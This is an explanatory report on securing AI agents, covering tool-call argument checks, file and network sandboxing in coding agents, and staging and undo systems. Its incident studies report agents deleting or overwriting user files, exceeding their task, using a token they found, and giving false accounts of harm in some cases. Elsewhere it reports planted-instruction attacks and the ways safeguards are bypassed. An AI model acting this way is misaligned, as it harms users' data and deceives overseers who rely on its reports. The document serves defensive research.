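| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, usually, the arguments have the right form | Whether the values are acceptable |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are acceptable |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the access key | Whether this amount, customer or destination is acceptable |

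None of the three had such a check by default. Mellafe Zuvic confirmed this for LangChain by giving it a prepared tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change on a simulated payment system.

Developers use these products to build their own applications, and the makers can't know which accounts a particular shop trusts. Someone therefore has to write the check, and these findings shouldn't be read as security flaws. LangChain also offers a component that pauses for human approval, but developers have to add it themselves. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

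Models do make calls like these. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. These were attempts in a closed test environment, not successful attacks on real systems.

### The ScopeGate check

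Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that stands between the model and its tools. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
check(call, context, policy):
    if the policy has no entry for the tool:
        deny
    for each argument that has a list of permitted values:
        if the value is not on its list:
            deny
    if the tool moves money:
        if the amount is not a finite number from 0 to the ceiling:
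            deny
    if the tool requires an idempotency key and the context has none:
        deny
    allow

    if any step causes an error:
        deny
```

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to detect repeated requests. The application, not the model, supplies the key.

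The model must also be unable to influence the policy. If it could add accounts to the permitted list, an attacker who tricked it into proposing a payment could also trick it into approving the recipient. In a coding agent, the file editor must not be able to change the policy or the program that checks calls against it.

In its author's tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters in account names and odd numerical values. Another model then spent 40 rounds trying to get past the check, using the reason given for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

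The tests were small, and the person who designed the check also designed the attacks. The 48 and 29 failed attempts don't establish a general success rate, because they are not a random sample of possible attacks. There is even less evidence on false refusals. If the ten legitimate calls had been a random sample, the result would still be consistent with ScopeGate wrongly refusing about a quarter of legitimate calls.

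The prepared attacks uncovered a bug in an early version of ScopeGate. Programming languages have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for the result of an invalid calculation. The early version denied any amount greater than the ceiling, but NaN never counts as greater than a number, so a refund of NaN passed. ScopeGate now requires a finite number within the range. A developer writing a similar check should also test for acceptable values instead of trying to list every unacceptable one.

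### Three refund calls

The developer can put this check in front of `refund_test`, the version of the refund tool that moves no money. The shop would need the same check before giving any agent the real tool. For the order under investigation, the policy permits one account, `acct_1042`, sets a £50 limit and requires an idempotency key. The application supplies a key with each call below.

| Call | Account permitted? | Amount in range? | Key present? | Result |
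|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 to `acct_1042` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| £500 to `acct_1042` | Yes | No | Not reached | Deny |
| £30 to `acct_7780` | No | Not reached | Not reached | Deny |

The developer can try all three calls without involving a model at all, by sending them straight to the checking program.

An allowed call can still be wrong, because the check cannot verify that the customer is owed £30. It also applies to each call separately, so ten £30 refunds with ten different keys would all pass, although they total £300. A shop that wants a daily limit has to keep a running total and include it in the check.

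ScopeGate compares each argument with its own list and does not relate one argument to another. If the list of accounts included every customer's, the agent could refund one customer's order to another customer. Ordinary code should therefore look up the order before the session and put only the account that paid for it on the list.

### Policies derived from the task

Writing a policy by hand is manageable for one refund tool but much harder for an assistant with dozens of tools and a different job every hour. So some researchers have tried to derive permissions from the user's request.

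*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy at the start of each task, before the agent has read anything from outside. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids a tool when the call's arguments meet set conditions. The runtime applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows.

The agent may learn later that it needs other permissions, so the model can propose a new policy after a tool returns its result. This is risky, because the result may contain planted instructions. Progent therefore compares the two policies with a solver, a program that can establish whether a logical statement always holds. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

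*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the current policy refuses. Any other change needs approval.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading those emails and posting on Slack go beyond the first policy, so they need approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the new policy immediately limits posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Following it would require expanding the policy again to allow sending email, and the approver can refuse.

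On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone, without later updates, reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deciding the permissions before the agent read any untrusted text. Only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions. Progent approved all of these expansions automatically in the main test. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded. However, the solver can't correct a first policy that allows too much or an approver's decision to accept the wrong expansion.

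*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does more of its rule-writing and checking before the agent goes into use. A model drafts general rules from tool descriptions, sample tasks and earlier failures. A solver searches for situations in which the rules would violate a fixed safety requirement, administrators review the result, and the rules then stay frozen. When a user makes a request, ActGov determines the smallest set of tools and resources the task needs and applies the frozen rules to each call within that set. A model still supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, so its mistakes can lead to wrong decisions.

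Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often needs outside content to determine what to act on. The results below are for the model DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
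| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Both systems stopped nearly all the attacks, so they differ mainly in how much useful work they allowed. On AgentDyn, Progent prevented most of the tasks from succeeding, which would make it hard to use for that kind of work. ActGov did far better there, but it had the advantage of rules learned from half of each benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, ActGov completed only 10% of the tasks. Policies derived from the task seem to work well on familiar jobs but to refuse far too much on unfamiliar ones.

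AGENTCAP, the permit system from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, relies on policies that people write for each application. It also tracks where important arguments came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but accepts the same recipient if the user named it, so policy writers don't have to predict every legitimate value. On AgentDojo under attack, with GPT-4o, agents completed 74.9% of their tasks with AGENTCAP and 59.6% with Progent, while attacks succeeded about equally often against both. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP used arguments or data fields that the policy writers had not marked for checking.

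A hand-written check is the better choice for the refund tool. The tool has few arguments, the shop knows the correct values, and anyone can read the whole policy in a minute. Derived policies make more sense for a general assistant whose tasks vary too much for anyone to write rules in advance. Neither approach helps much with the coding agent's shell, where the important argument is a line of free text and any rule about it is another command pattern.

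## Deciding which files the agent can read and change

A developer can limit which files an agent may use without predicting the commands it will write. Every program needs the operating system to open a file for it, and the operating system can deny the request. Rules about shell commands, by contrast, depend on how the agent words each command.

Reading and changing need separate decisions because a backup or version history can often reverse an unwanted change but not an unwanted read. Once a password is in the prompt, the runtime has usually sent it to the company that runs the model and saved it in a transcript, so the only remedy is to replace the password. Products nevertheless restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but according to Anthropic it can read almost the whole computer,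 including credential files.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 runtimes, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

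Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. The results below cover the 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding those where the answer was unknown.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Was there harm outside the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
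| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| Did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user permanently lost something. While installing an MCP server, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted the file, along with the user's server settings and tokens. Another tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats `~` as shorthand for that directory.

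Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports. Many reports had more than one.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Runtime | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), rigid permission policy (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), approval requests too unclear to judge (31) |

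The wrong actions include 76 in which the model pursued the wrong goal, 50 in which it went beyond the task and 27 in which it misused a tool. For example, one agent searched the user's entire home directory for a file that was supposed to be in the project. In 38 of the reports of instructions not followed, the model ignored the instruction, and in 28 it had lost the instruction through compaction.

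The most common safeguard failure, found in 77 reports, was restricting the built-in file tools while still allowing the same actions through the shell. In another 52, a filter misclassified a command because it checked the command's text instead of its effect. Sandboxes caused problems in 41 reports, either by blocking legitimate work such as test suites or by allowing harm to files inside the sandbox.

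These figures can't show how often agents misuse files or which product is safest, since a popular product will attract more reports. The 83 weaknesses probably inflate the count for runtimes, since many are likely to be runtime flaws by nature. Leaks are probably underrepresented, because the cases that users never noticed were typically silent thefts of credentials, and security researchers had to supply them.

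The study still suggests that a boundary around the project would address much of the harm to outside files, but 58% of the cases involved no harm outside the project. The agent needs to write inside the project to do its job, so protection there has to come from version history, backups and review.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance do not suit agents, and propose YoloFS, a file system that holds changes for review. Loose policies let agents overwrite credential files, while strict ones led users to turn the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These failures are a good argument for flexible access to ordinary files, but a much weaker one for flexible access to login keys, because an agent fixing code almost never needs to read them.

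### What each layer covers

An ignore file lists files that an agent's tools should skip, but products differ in how they apply it. Developers already use `.gitignore` to keep files out of version control. Docker's agent runtime also hides those files from listings and searches, but its file reader can still open them. A separate file, `.agentsignore`, blocks the runtime's file tools from reading or writing the files it lists, though Docker warns that it is not a sandbox.

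Cursor's built-in tools always check its ignore file, `.cursorignore`. According to a Cursor reply in *Documentation feedback*, a forum thread from June 2026, it also applies to shell commands, but only those that run inside the sandbox. A July reply in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* adds that the project must be a Git repository for this to work, because searching an unlimited folder for matching files could take too long. In a folder without Git, a developer could see that the file reader is blocked from opening a file and wrongly conclude that the shell is too.

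A path rule is a permission rule that names a file or folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for `Read(./.env)` in Claude Code covers the `.env` file in the current directory. The runtime applies the rule to its own file tools and, when the sandbox is on, adds it to the sandbox's restrictions. But the sandbox setting `denyRead` has no effect on the built-in reader, so a deny rule is the better choice for a file that neither the file tools nor sandboxed commands should open. A deny rule is also harder for users in an organisation to undo. University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing* notes that users can't override a deny rule in managed settings, but can widen the sandbox's read access with their own settings. Anthropic provides a separate lock to prevent users from widening that access.

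An operating-system sandbox limits a running command and every program the command starts. Three mechanisms are common:

- Bubblewrap, a Linux program, starts a command with a view of the file system that contains only the paths the runtime chose.
- Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up access to files. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove them.
- Seatbelt, which Apple builds into macOS, applies a profile of permitted operations to a process.

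All three are far stronger than matching command text, but they restrict access by path, so the sandbox will let the agent read a second copy of a secret under another name unless a rule covers that name too. Joshi advises that a rule against reading a file should also prevent commands from renaming the file or any folder above it, since the file's new path may fall outside the rule.

Developers should also find out what happens when a sandbox can't start. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the developer turns on the `failIfUnavailable` setting. Codex on macOS won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

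A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole runtime, including the tool servers and hooks it starts, but it hides only what the developer leaves outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

Secrets can also reach a command through environment variables, named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. Claude Code can remove variables before it runs a sandboxed command, but it has no built-in list, so the developer has to name each one. Joshi describes removing every variable whose name suggests it holds a secret. This catches secrets nobody thought to list, but a tool that needs a token then needs explicit approval to get it. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it installs software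 and removes them before the agent starts.

Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) substitutes the real value in requests to approved addresses, so the agent can use the secret without ever holding it. This is useful for a token used to download packages, but it would be a mistake to give the agent the shop's live payment key this way, because the agent could still pay refunds if the payment service is an approved address.

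The table shows what each layer typically covers.

| Layer | Built-in file tool | Shell command | Tool server | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore file | Yes | Only if a sandbox applies it | No | No |
| Path rule | Yes | Partly, or fully if a sandbox applies it | No | No |
| Sandbox for commands | Codex yes, Claude Code no | Yes | No | No |
| Container around the runtime | Yes | Yes | If it runs inside | Yes |
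| Secrets removed from the environment | Not relevant | Yes | If the runtime does this for every process | If the runtime does this for every process |

The container row applies only to files outside the container.

### Gaps that remain when the layers combine

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, tried to keep part of a scientific program that simulates fluid flow secret from Claude Code. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler still has to read those files to turn the source code into a program that can run.

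Roy listed fifteen ways the protected text could reach the agent and checked which controls covered each one.

| Covered by | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Both permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The five gaps were a tool server, a hook, the repository's version history, a build script the agent could run, and the compiler, which can print a file instead of compiling it. The container covered none of them because the whole project was inside it.

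Most of this analysis is based on documented behaviour rather than experiments. Roy tried two of the fifteen with decoy files, and Claude Code refused both. Nobody else checked the classifications, and they describe one configuration, so they don't predict how often an attack would succeed. Still, if the compiler is allowed to read a file and the agent is allowed to run the compiler, the agent can obtain the contents. No rule about paths can distinguish reading the file to compile it from reading it to give the agent its contents.

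A possible solution is to keep the protected files under a second user account, which runs the build and returns only filtered results. This takes more work, and the filter has to withhold some of the error messages that the agent needs to fix its code. Roy considers it suitable when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent is editing.

The same project shows how much upkeep a list of forbidden commands can need. Roy's deny list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, while the files it protected stayed the same. The last revision only blocked 15 commands from a file that the list had overlooked. The rules already blocked those commands from the protected folder.

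*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead checks each file access as it happens, by intercepting the requests that programs make to the operating system. It handles routine requests with fixed rules and saved decisions, and uses a language model to assess how necessary and safe the others seem for the task. In one test, a tool described as checking a code change also tried to delete a system password file. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

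AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. It added an average of 47 seconds per task. The comparison was with an unsupervised agent and did not include an operating-system sandbox like those in Codex or Claude Code, so it's unclear how much protection AgentBouncer would add to a sandbox. About 36 attacks still succeeded, which is too many if the files include live payment keys. Such a system makes more sense for files whose use is hard to predict than as a replacement for a fixed rule about secrets.

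### Defaults in four products

The table shows the default settings in Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot for the code editor VS Code. It combines a comparison by Zhong and colleagues with documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Product | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read and edit freely | Ask | On |
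| Claude Code | Read freely, ask before editing | Ask | Off |
| Cursor | Read and edit freely | Read and edit freely | On |
| Copilot in VS Code | Read freely, ask before editing | Refuse | Off |

No product is strictest in every column. For example, Copilot's file tools block access to files outside the project, but its shell commands have no sandbox unless the user turns it on. Copilot's feature for excluding files doesn't restrict these commands, because neither the command-line agent nor agent mode in code editors supports it, according to GitHub's documentation as Roy quotes it.

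OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex:

- `read-only` lets the agent inspect files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`, the usual mode for local work, also lets it edit files and run routine commands within the project.
- `danger-full-access` removes the limits on files and the network.

Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others. This is sensible because version history makes it much easier to reverse a bad edit.

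Inside the project, Codex still prevents writes to `.git`, which holds the version history, and to `.codex` and `.agents`. Claude Code's sandbox protects Claude Code's settings and hooks, along with several files that other programs run automatically. Without this protection, the agent could change its own permissions or plant code that runs later outside the sandbox. Codex's rule also prevents the agent from saving a commit from inside the sandbox, because that requires writing to `.git`.

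A sandbox that is on by default can still let an agent read a very broad range of files. In *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project*, a user reported that an agent fixing compilation errors had started searching the user's home folder, even though commands ran automatically only in the sandbox. The user noticed only because macOS began asking for permission to open personal folders.

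Codex now has permission profiles, still in beta, which can limit reading as well as writing. But Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer however it was configured. OpenAI may have fixed this since. Users can also lose the protection by accident, because Codex normally ignores the permission profile, including its rules against reading secrets, if the older setting `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file it loads.

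### Why network limits belong with read limits

Limiting an agent's network access can reduce the damage when a read limit fails, because a stolen login key is useful to an attacker only if it leaves the computer. Anthropic points out that file and network limits also protect each other. An agent under an attacker's control could send out login keys if it had open network access, or alter the system to get around the network limits if it had unrestricted file access.

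Codex blocks network access for commands by default. A developer who turns on network access should usually turn on the network proxy too, because the two are separate settings.

| Network access | Network proxy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any address |
| On | On | Only addresses that the domain rules allow |

A developer who wants the agent to download one package can easily open every address by mistake, by turning on network access and leaving the proxy off. With the proxy on, Codex blocks every outside address the developer hasn't allowed, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Codex also blocks local and private addresses by default, which keeps commands from reaching other services on the developer's machine or office network.

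If the list of approved addresses includes a site where anyone can store files, such as GitHub, an attacker may be able to receive data there. Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic by default, so it can't detect secrets in that traffic.

Network limits on commands also don't cover every tool. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains doesn't apply to the built-in web reader, which follows its own permission rules. And no such limit can stop the runtime from sending the model what the agent has read, because the agent needs that connection to work. A developer who doesn't want the model's provider to receive a secret has to keep the agent from reading it.

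### Whether an agent may read a project's own secret files

A coding agent rarely needs to read the login keys in the user's home directory, so the decision to block access to them is easy. Joshi argues that a runtime should hide these keys from every tool in every mode, though his own runtime, Crewroom, did not yet do this when he tested it. The decision is harder for a secret file inside the project, because the program the agent is working on may need that file to run.

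The main argument for allowing access is that the agent can continue ordinary work. Tests may fail without the settings in `.env`, and sometimes a wrong setting is the bug. Many such files contain nothing more sensitive than the password to a test database. Blocking too much can also cause problems. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user of a Google coding tool reported that the sandbox blocked everything listed in `.gitignore`, including the libraries the project needed. One of the user's workarounds was to disable the `.gitignore` file between commits, which would remove the protection from any secrets it listed.

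The argument against letting an agent read files that contain secrets is that a leak can't be reversed, and the agent can cause one without bad intentions. It might print the file while looking for a setting, or follow a planted instruction to send it somewhere. An overeager agent may also use the secrets it finds, as the PocketOS agent did with an access token.

The main reason to block a settings file is that it contains credentials that real services accept. The developer should block such a file and provide a replacement with test credentials. If every value is harmless, blocking the file adds little security and may break the tests. The agent can usually work from the setting names, which the developer can list in a sample file without the values.

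Blocking the agent from a live `.env` doesn't protect the file if the tests can still read it, because the agent could edit a test to print it. Roy's compiler had the same problem, but here the shop can avoid it because the tests don't need live keys.

### File access for the refund bug

The developer sorts the files by what the agent needs for the refund bug.

| Files | Read | Change |
|---|---|---|
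| Source code and tests | Yes | Yes |
| `.env.test`, with test credentials | Yes | No |
| `.env`, with live keys | No | No |
| The agent's permission settings and refund policy | Yes | No |
| Login keys and other personal files | No | No |
| Programs and libraries needed for the tests | Yes | No |

The safest way to block access to `.env` is for the developer to give the agent a fresh copy of the repository. The copy won't include `.env` because the file isn't under version control. If someone once committed the file by mistake, its old contents are still in the version history, and the shop should replace those keys whether or not it uses an agent.

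A rule against reading `.env` is still useful in case somebody adds the file later. In Codex, a permission profile for the task could look like this:

```
default_permissions = "refund-fix"

[permissions.refund-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.refund-fix.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.refund-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"
".env.test" = "read"
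```

The profile starts from Codex's standard workspace permissions, blocks the rest of the computer and then allows the basic files that common tools need. The final part blocks `.env` and prevents changes to `.env.test`. If the refund policy is in the repository, it needs a `read` line too. The developer may also have to allow the folder where the test software is installed.

An exact path is easy to understand but covers only that file. The pattern `**/*.env` also covers `.env` files in subfolders, but it misses files such as `.env.production`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need a limit on how many folder levels it searches for matches, and any matching file below that limit would remain readable.

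The shell needs no network access, because the developer installs the project's libraries before the session. `refund_test` and the code-hosting tool run as tool servers outside the command sandbox, so they can still connect to the network, and the profile doesn't limit which files they open. The developer runs both in a container with their own restricted credentials and without the shop's `.env`.

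The agent could still reach the live keys through code that the developer runs. If it changes a test and the developer later runs that test in the original folder, the test can read the real `.env`. The developer should therefore read the agent's changes before running them outside the sandbox.

A planted dummy secret can show whether the read limits work. Joshi recommends this method for environment variables, and it works for files too.

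1. In the agent's copy of the repository, create a `.env` file that contains only a made-up value, such as `DUMMY-REFUND-7316`. Put a different made-up value in a new file beside the login keys, and another in an environment variable that the runtime should remove.
2. Ask the agent to report each file's contents with the file reader and then through the shell, and to look for the variable in the shell. Repeat the file requests with any tool server that can open files.
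3. Check that each refusal came from the runtime or the operating system. If the model simply declined to try, the test hasn't reached the controls.
4. Search the whole session transcript for the made-up values, including the results of failed commands.
5. Have the agent read an ordinary source file and run the tests, to make sure that the limits still allow the work.

The developer should never test with real keys, because a failed test would leak them. In Claude Code, the agent has to run the shell commands itself, since commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a helper that runs a command inside its sandbox without involving a model, which makes it easier to tell whether the sandbox blocks an action or the model just declines to try it.

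## Holding changes back so that they can be reviewed or undone

Staging can protect the refund code from a bad edit, which file permissions can't do. The agent works freely on provisional changes, and when it finishes, a person reviews the result and accepts or discards it.

Reviewing held-back changes after the agent has run its commands usually gives a person better information than approving each command beforehand. A developer asked to approve `make package` sees only a routine command, but the later review can show that it deleted the source folder. A single review also interrupts the work less, although it takes longer if the agent has changed a lot. The main difficulty is that the person can accept or discard only the changes that the staging method captured, and every common method misses some.

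### What each method captures

Most developers already use a form of staging when they work on a separate branch in Git, the usual version-control system. But Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files in one repository. It misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete unless a sandbox protects it, as Codex's does.

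Git's undo commands can also leave many changes in place. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials in which a scripted agent made a mistake and then tried to continue after an undo. `git restore` and `git reset` each left a median of 73 differences, because they don't remove files that Git doesn't track, and the agent could not continue properly in any trial. Adding `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, let the agent continue properly in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions. `git clean` can also delete a developer's own untracked work.

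Undoing the last commit is risky if other people use the branch. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* after a colleague had added a commit on top of the agent's. The undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

Many agent products save checkpoints, but these differ in what they restore. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that LangChain's checkpoints save the conversation and the progress of the work, so going back to one does not undo a database update. *DeltaBox* (2026) says that such checkpoints can't reverse what commands did to the computer. Sandbox products such as E2B save files and running programs, but only those inside the sandbox.

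A copy-on-write layer leaves the original files unchanged and copies a file when the agent first changes it. Linux includes a version called OverlayFS. A single layer holds the combined result of every command, so the agent can't undo only the last one. Adding a new layer for each command would make that possible, but extra layers slow file operations, and OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots in tests by Zhong and colleagues.

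| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git branch and pull request | Tracked files, at each commit | Ignored files, files outside the repository, running programs, outside services |
| Conversation checkpoint | Messages and progress | The effects of commands |
| Sandbox checkpoint | Files and running programs in the sandbox | Outside services |
| Copy-on-write layer | All file changes together | The effects of single commands, running programs, outside services |
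| Staging file system | File changes after each command | Running programs, outside services |

### How YoloFS works

YoloFS, the staging file system built by Zhong and colleagues, runs on Linux and sits between the agent's commands and the real files.

1. When a command changes a file, YoloFS puts a copy in a separate store and changes the copy. If a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. Later commands see these changes, but the real files stay as they were.
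2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. It records snapshots in a journal instead of adding layers, so they don't slow down ordinary file operations as they accumulate.
3. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can get them back if returning was a mistake.
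4. For sensitive files, YoloFS applies access rules in advance. The user can allow or deny access to a path, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. When a command reaches a path that requires a question, YoloFS pauses it until the user answers, and refuses access if no answer comes in time. The user can save the answer as a rule.
5. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real files, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes or answer YoloFS's questions.

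Suppose the shop's test command runs a malicious library that tries to read the developer's login keys. With the default settings, YoloFS would prompt the developer about the key file. That prompt is much easier to judge than a request to run the tests.

### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues created 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check the code's style deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any.

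In the other three, the agent saw the changes but thought they were normal. For example, an installation script replaced the project's settings, including `.env`, with production defaults, and the agent considered this "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment did not test whether a real user would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to notice. An agent would probably miss more in a build that changes thousands of files.

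A second experiment used 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or deleting.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS made no permission requests for work inside the project, while Claude Code on its own averaged 0.8 per task. But the count leaves out the final review, and a script approved every request, so the experiment measured interruptions but not the quality of people's decisions. Codex interrupted just as rarely because it can write directly to the project. YoloFS has the advantage over Codex that the user can still discard those changes.

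YoloFS added little delay. It read and wrote large files at within about 2% of the speed of Linux's standard file system. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds.

### Staging messages, payments and other outside actions

YoloFS can't hold back an email or a payment. Developers have several other ways to make such actions provisional:

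- The agent can write a draft without having permission to send it. The service has to offer separate permissions for writing and sending.
- In a dry run, a command reports what it would do without doing it. For example, `git push --dry-run` shows which branches a push would update. The report can be out of date by the time the real command runs.
- A test account lets the agent use the real software with made-up customers and money.
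- With delayed sending, the runtime puts a request in a queue until a person or a program releases it. The agent gets no real reply in the meantime, so it can't do any work that depends on one.

Cordon combines delayed sending with staged files. It treats a whole task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that the system accepts or rejects together. It writes file changes to a provisional copy and holds outside actions in an "effect outbox". It also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. When the task is ready, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the approved actions, or discards them all.

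Checking the whole task can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log before sending it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action, and it stopped all 45 in time. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. However, each workflow was run against only one of nine kinds of existing defence, and combining several would probably stop more than 14. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, since every workflow contained a violation. On ordinary benchmark tasks, the agent did about as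 well with Cordon as without it, which is somewhat reassuring.

Cordon's undo left no differences in the 15 trials that Git had handled badly, and the agent could continue in all of them. The workflows took an average of 31.4 seconds when all of Cordon's approval requests were accepted, and 25.6 seconds without Cordon. Cordon can only hold back actions that pass through it, so a plugin with hidden effects could still act immediately.

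### Reversing changes that have already happened

Some systems let an outside change happen but keep a way to reverse it, called a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) traces this idea to a 1987 database paper. *Planarian* describes a runtime of the same name that combines compensating actions with checkpoints of files and running programs.

Before the agent changes a database, Planarian saves the rows that the change will affect. It then makes the change and records which rows were touched. To return to a checkpoint, it undoes the database changes in reverse order and restores the files and programs. It blocks any call it has no logic to reverse. This is a cautious default, but someone has to write the reversing logic for every service the agent uses. The prototype covers only database commands.

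Planarian added about 1% to the time needed for nine system-administration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. On the same administration tasks, taking a full snapshot each time added 20%. These measurements came from replaying recorded tool calls, but they suggest that frequent checkpoints need not slow an agent much.

A bigger problem is that Guo and colleagues assume nobody else changes the data before the undo. This may be true of a test database, but customers keep placing orders in a shop's live one. In a small experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row added later. With files, restoring an old copy also erased other people's later edits in every test, while merging the versions kept edits to a separate paragraph. When both edits changed the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

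### What cannot be undone

According to Waghmare and Sufi, restoring an earlier state exactly requires a complete record of it and permission to put it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, and the shop's actions might fit as follows.

| Class | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| No effect | Listing the open pull requests |
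| Restorable | Editing code in the agent's own copy |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Opening a pull request by mistake, then closing it |
| Hard to recover | Paying a refund to the wrong customer |
| Irreversible | Emailing customer details to a stranger |

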